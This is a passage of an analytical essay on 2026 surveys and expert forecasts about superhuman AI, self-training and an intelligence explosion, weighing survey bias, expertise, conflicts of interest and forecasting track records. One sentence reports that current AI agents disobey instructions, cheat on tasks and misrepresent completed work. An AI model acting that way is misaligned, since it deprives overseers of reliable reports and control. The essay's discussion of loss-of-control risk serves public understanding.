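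An even more selective survey took place in February 2026 at a meeting about existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The published data come from 59 leading figures in AI safety who agreed to share their answers. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objects that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared certain views, gave them memos arguing for some of those views, and then polled them. The commenter guesses that the invited group represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. A survey like this can show what that community believes, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that they are right.

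*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions. Wanting a slowdown is also not a forecast, since researchers may want one because they think superhuman AI is close or because they think today's systems already do too much harm.

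### Who replied

85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its 2023 survey. The results are skewed if their views differ from the respondents' views. For example, if the respondents give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the others would give it 40%, the average across everyone contacted is 41.5%.

The best-known critic is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the perspective of people who see AI as a threat to human existence. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are. It might also make researchers seem to expect very capable AI sooner than they do, since people who dismiss the risk often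 think such systems are far away.

Grace replies that most people could not have skipped the survey over its content, because the invitation said only that it was about the future of AI progress. It also offered $50 to everyone who took part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest over the questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only its first three pages. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested they might make up 10% of those who didn't reply, which Grace considers unlikely.

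AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were less likely to reply. People who had studied in Asia were slightly under-represented, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for that would make the forecast slightly earlier, not later as the critics suspect.

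This careful defence makes a large bias from people leaving the survey unlikely, but it is less complete for forecasts of progress than for fears about extinction. Grace's best argument is that researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else, 5%. That check doesn't cover the dates they forecast. Comparing jobs and citations also cannot rule out that people with the same background differ in their opinions.

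A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the answer as no. Grace notes that the survey's response rate was only 4%. The two results may also be compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

### What makes someone an expert

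The AI Impacts survey was open only to researchers with a recent paper at a leading conference or in a leading journal. This requirement selects people who understand how machine learning works, but it has two drawbacks for predicting the effects of self-training.

The leading companies publish little about how they train their best models, so many of the people who know most about those methods may have no recent paper and never be invited to take part. If those who are invited resemble other researchers in industry, they are less likely to reply. An author who works on medical images also counts as much as one who trains language models.

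The other drawback is that doing research and predicting its progress are different skills. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite studies in which experts forecast poorly in their own fields. Their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, an order that looks doubtful after 2026. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, but the groups compared had only about 50 members each, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

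Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive. Grace uses figures like this to show that activists didn't dominate the survey, but the same figures also mean that most of the predicted dates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics, rather than for expertise in AI. Research shows that their advantage in geopolitics persists for years. It is less clear that it carries over to AI, where there are fewer precedents and a forecast for 2047 can't be scored until then.

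Averaging thousands of guesses cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that most respondents share. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates but defends collecting them, because governments deciding how to regulate AI already rely on some view of its future. That seems right, since an average of informed guesses is better than one official's unstated guess. But two ways of asking gave answers 17 years apart, which is too large a difference to ignore.

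### The missing question about self-training

No survey seems to have asked researchers about the claim itself, that AI trained mainly on experience it generates will surpass the best human experts, including in fields where no program can check the answers. The related questions about high-level machine intelligence cover AI developed by any method. The AAAI panel asked about scaling up existing AI approaches, and AI Impacts' question about an intelligence explosion concerns what happens after machines have taken over research.

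METR (2025) asked about step 5 more directly in a pilot study with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. This is better than asking for a date because it isolates one step of the argument.

A survey could ask about the other steps in the same way. It might ask how likely models are to keep improving for ten years by training on their own output and, if they do, how likely their skill at mathematics and programming is to carry over to management or law. Two researchers who both answer 2047 today may disagree completely about which step is the obstacle, and readers can't tell this from the date.

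## The public statements and forecasts of 2026, and whether they show a consensus

In surveys, many researchers answer the same question, but news reports mostly quote a few well-known ones. In autumn 2026, some of the best-known warned that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own development. But prominent researchers disagree about whether AI will become superhuman at everything, how soon, and whether self-training is the way to get there.

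### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

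The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. It states that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research could cause one, but that much uncertainty remains. Its firmest forecast is that AI is heading towards doing most of this research within a few years, and may end up doing all of it.

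Coverage left out some of this caution. Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that, according to the authors, models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, but explained further down that the authors consider it far from certain.

The warning is a jointly written paper, not a petition, but its authors still endorse its argument that there is a plausible route to an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare for one. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research organisation where Chan works, lists the measures they want, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and having governments develop ways to slow that research down. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance could support all of this because the stakes are so high.

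The authors also don't claim that AI will become superhuman at everything, so the year's most prominent warning leaves step 4 open. They write that an explosion could let AI surpass human experts "across most domains", and that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. They credit synthetic data and fast, checkable feedback with recent progress in mathematics and coding, but leave open how widely this approach will work. In biology, for instance, AI may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

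Its most striking number is that AI could make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. The calculation starts when AI already does all the research. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, about its recent pace, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

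and by that point progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

The 76% comes from estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% range includes values below 1, which would rule out runaway progress. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. Chan and colleagues disclose all of this, but mostly in an appendix and notes that few journalists will have read.

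The authors include Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. Sutton and Yann LeCun, two other Turing Award winners, are absent, but this is weak evidence that they disagree, since the organisers may not have asked them.

### Possible, likely, near, and by self-training

Someone who talks about superhuman AI may be claiming that superhuman general ability is possible, that it is likely, that it is near, or that self-training will produce it. The forecasts below are mostly about whether it is near, and they don't all describe the same milestone.

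| Who | When | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Most AI research automated within a few years, after which an explosion "could" follow |
| Nathan Lambert | October 2026 | Superhuman engineering of AI systems in a few years, but not general superintelligence |
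| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Richard Sutton | July 2026 | AGI in 5, 10 or even 20 years |

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks superhuman general ability is impossible. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of language models, has said for years that machines will one day surpass people in every field. Most of those who give a date also seem to think this will probably happen eventually.

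People disagree widely about timing, but less than their headline dates suggest. Erdil's median is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, so he could have signed the September warning without changing his forecast.

Sutton is known for expecting superhuman AI to take decades, and in June 2025 he predicted that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of a lecture. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a conference in China that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. AGI and superintelligence are different milestones, so he may have changed his mind less than the two forecasts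 suggest.

Sutton's views also show how little researchers agree on the route. He co-wrote the best-known argument for learning from experience, but he told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that synthetic data is "a big mistake" and that language models cover about a quarter of intelligence. His co-founder Khurram Javed said that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, so progress depends on human experts. They would rather have an agent learn from its own actions, build its own simulator, and correct that simulator when it is wrong.

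The experiments with self-written tasks weaken Javed's objection somewhat. Absolute Zero's model wrote its own puzzles, although people designed the loop and its rewards. But Sutton and Patel, who both forecast that AI will match the best experts within about five years, still give incompatible accounts of how it will do so. They disagree about whether synthetic text, which Patel counts as a main source of recent progress, is a promising approach.

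Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes another distinction that matters for step 5, pointing out that AI systems could build better successors, generation after generation, without progress becoming explosive. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects something like this. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will soon be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on many chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

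### How the sceptics responded

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. LeCun, who used to work at Meta, joked in reply that an AI that still can't drive is an odd kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

Driverless taxis already operate in several cities, so LeCun presumably means that the systems that prove theorems can't learn to drive as a teenager does. That's a reasonable objection to calling them general, but a weaker one to the claim about cognitive fields, because an AI could outperform every scientist and lawyer and still drive badly.

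The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found it alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work. He writes that nobody would have needed the mathematician if AGI had arrived.

Marcus is probably right about how much Alpöge mattered, since Claude had failed in August with less help. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus had also been too pessimistic about mathematics. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

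Other well-known sceptics made their main arguments before 2026, so the year's results test those arguments. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people too easily mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. The mathematical proofs are successes at one kind of task, so they don't refute this. The rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against it.

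Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI forecasters have since matched professionals on Metaculus, so the prediction has held so far, but only narrowly.

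In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Chan and colleagues cite it in their list of weaknesses, which includes disobeying instructions, cheating on tasks and misrepresenting completed work. People who warn of an explosion and people who doubt it therefore agree about much of what today's systems are like. They disagree mainly about how soon the weaknesses will go away.

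### Shared evidence and social circles

Twenty-two names are less impressive if the people behind them rely on the same few measurements. If *n* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts helps about as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 22 forecasters, the result is about 1.9 if the correlation is 0.5 and about 4.2 if it is 0.2. Nobody has measured the correlation among these authors, but there are reasons to think it is high.

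Chan and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and Patel all use Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does and METR's figures on how long a task AI can complete. A mistake in either set of figures would therefore affect nearly every prominent forecast. Chan and colleagues' paper also thanks Anson Ho, who co-wrote the estimates of *r* that it uses, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose ideas Patel and Han discuss in their work on training data. There is nothing improper about asking leading specialists for comments.

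Experts in every field share evidence, and they ought to agree when it is good. Relying on shared data is a bigger problem in AI because outsiders can't check much of it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the figures needed to judge the risk exist only inside AI companies, and they ask governments to make the companies report them. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is heavily redacted.

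### Money, headlines and the word "general"

Salvaggio emphasises commercial interest. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio says that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the report. METR took no payment for it, but Anthropic benefited from the timing.

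At least five of the September warning's authors also have posts at large AI companies. They include Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz, as well as the economist Anton Korinek, who lists Anthropic among his affiliations. A fifth is Dawn Song. Stan cites a report that she is Meta's vice president of AI research, although the paper lists only her position at Berkeley.

It would be odd, however, for companies to advertise themselves by asking for auditors in their offices and for government powers to halt their research. A cynic might answer that strict rules hurt small companies more than large ones. The paper raises a similar worry, that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

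Journalists and campaigners also choose whom to quote and which end of a range to report. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) attributes to "experts" the view that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports that Hinton and Bengio expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". Such phrases give the earliest date someone considers plausible, not their best guess. A journalist could use the same phrasing to report that Sutton expects AGI in as little as five years.

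The word "general" also causes confusion. Wang, LeCun and Marcus all accept that the Riemann proof is real, so part of their dispute is about what counts as superintelligence. Even Chan and colleagues say in a note that the "superhuman" systems they mean could be so in only some fields. Readers who take "superhuman" to mean better than people at everything will see more agreement than there is.

Salvaggio also cites evidence for his doubt that skill at checkable tasks is enough for AI research. In a study from summer 2026, AI agents received the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design the research, carry it out and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the agents' work.

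The agents could build the software for their experiments but failed at almost everything else. They kept following approaches that had clearly stopped working and made poor use of feedback. The graders may have been hard on approaches different from their own, but that wouldn't explain why the agents kept following ones that had failed.

Chan and colleagues cite more encouraging research. In some situations, AI is better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work, and an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. The studies measure different things. Picking the better of two ideas is easier than noticing halfway through a project that one's own idea was bad, and automated research would need both.

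### Changed minds and sceptics' interests

Sceptics have careers and companies to protect too. Sutton and Javed are raising money for Oak Lab, and Sutton said in the Sequoia interview that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. He also suggested that language models might be at risk if his approach succeeds. LeCun has started a company that pursues a different approach to AI. Marcus has spent years arguing publicly that language models are overrated. Having such interests doesn't make the sceptics or the researchers at Anthropic wrong.

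Several people have shortened their timelines. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. In September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

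These changes of mind are stronger evidence than a prediction from someone who has always expected superhuman AI soon, because people don't like to admit mistakes in public. But they aren't independent of one another. Patel and the AI Futures Project both moved their dates within days of METR's report, and Patel was also reacting to the progress in mathematics. Christiano announced his change of mind along with a new job on the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, so he isn't an outsider.

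### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Readers can judge experts by their past forecasts, without guessing at their motives. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened, and found that most people had expected slower progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
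| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

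Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected to happen within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

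The surprises continued after Todd's article. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035.

Todd openly reports his misses, including the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a problem like this by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes for predicting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. When a test is new, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

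If most forecasters underestimated progress because they doubted the same trend, they made one error that showed up on many tests. Their record is therefore less informative than the same number of independent errors would be. They could overestimate progress if the trend slows down.

Those eighteen months were also a short and unusually good period for AI. Over longer periods, some famous forecasts have been much too optimistic. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and Sutskever expected robotics to be solved by 2020.

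The record also consists almost entirely of things that are easy to measure, such as test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which are better indicators of whether machines can do most people's jobs. Someone who underestimated AI's scores on FrontierMath has good reason to bring forward their dates for mathematics and programming. It's much less clear how far they should move their date for an AI that runs a company better than anyone alive, because none of the forecasts Todd scored was about that kind of work.
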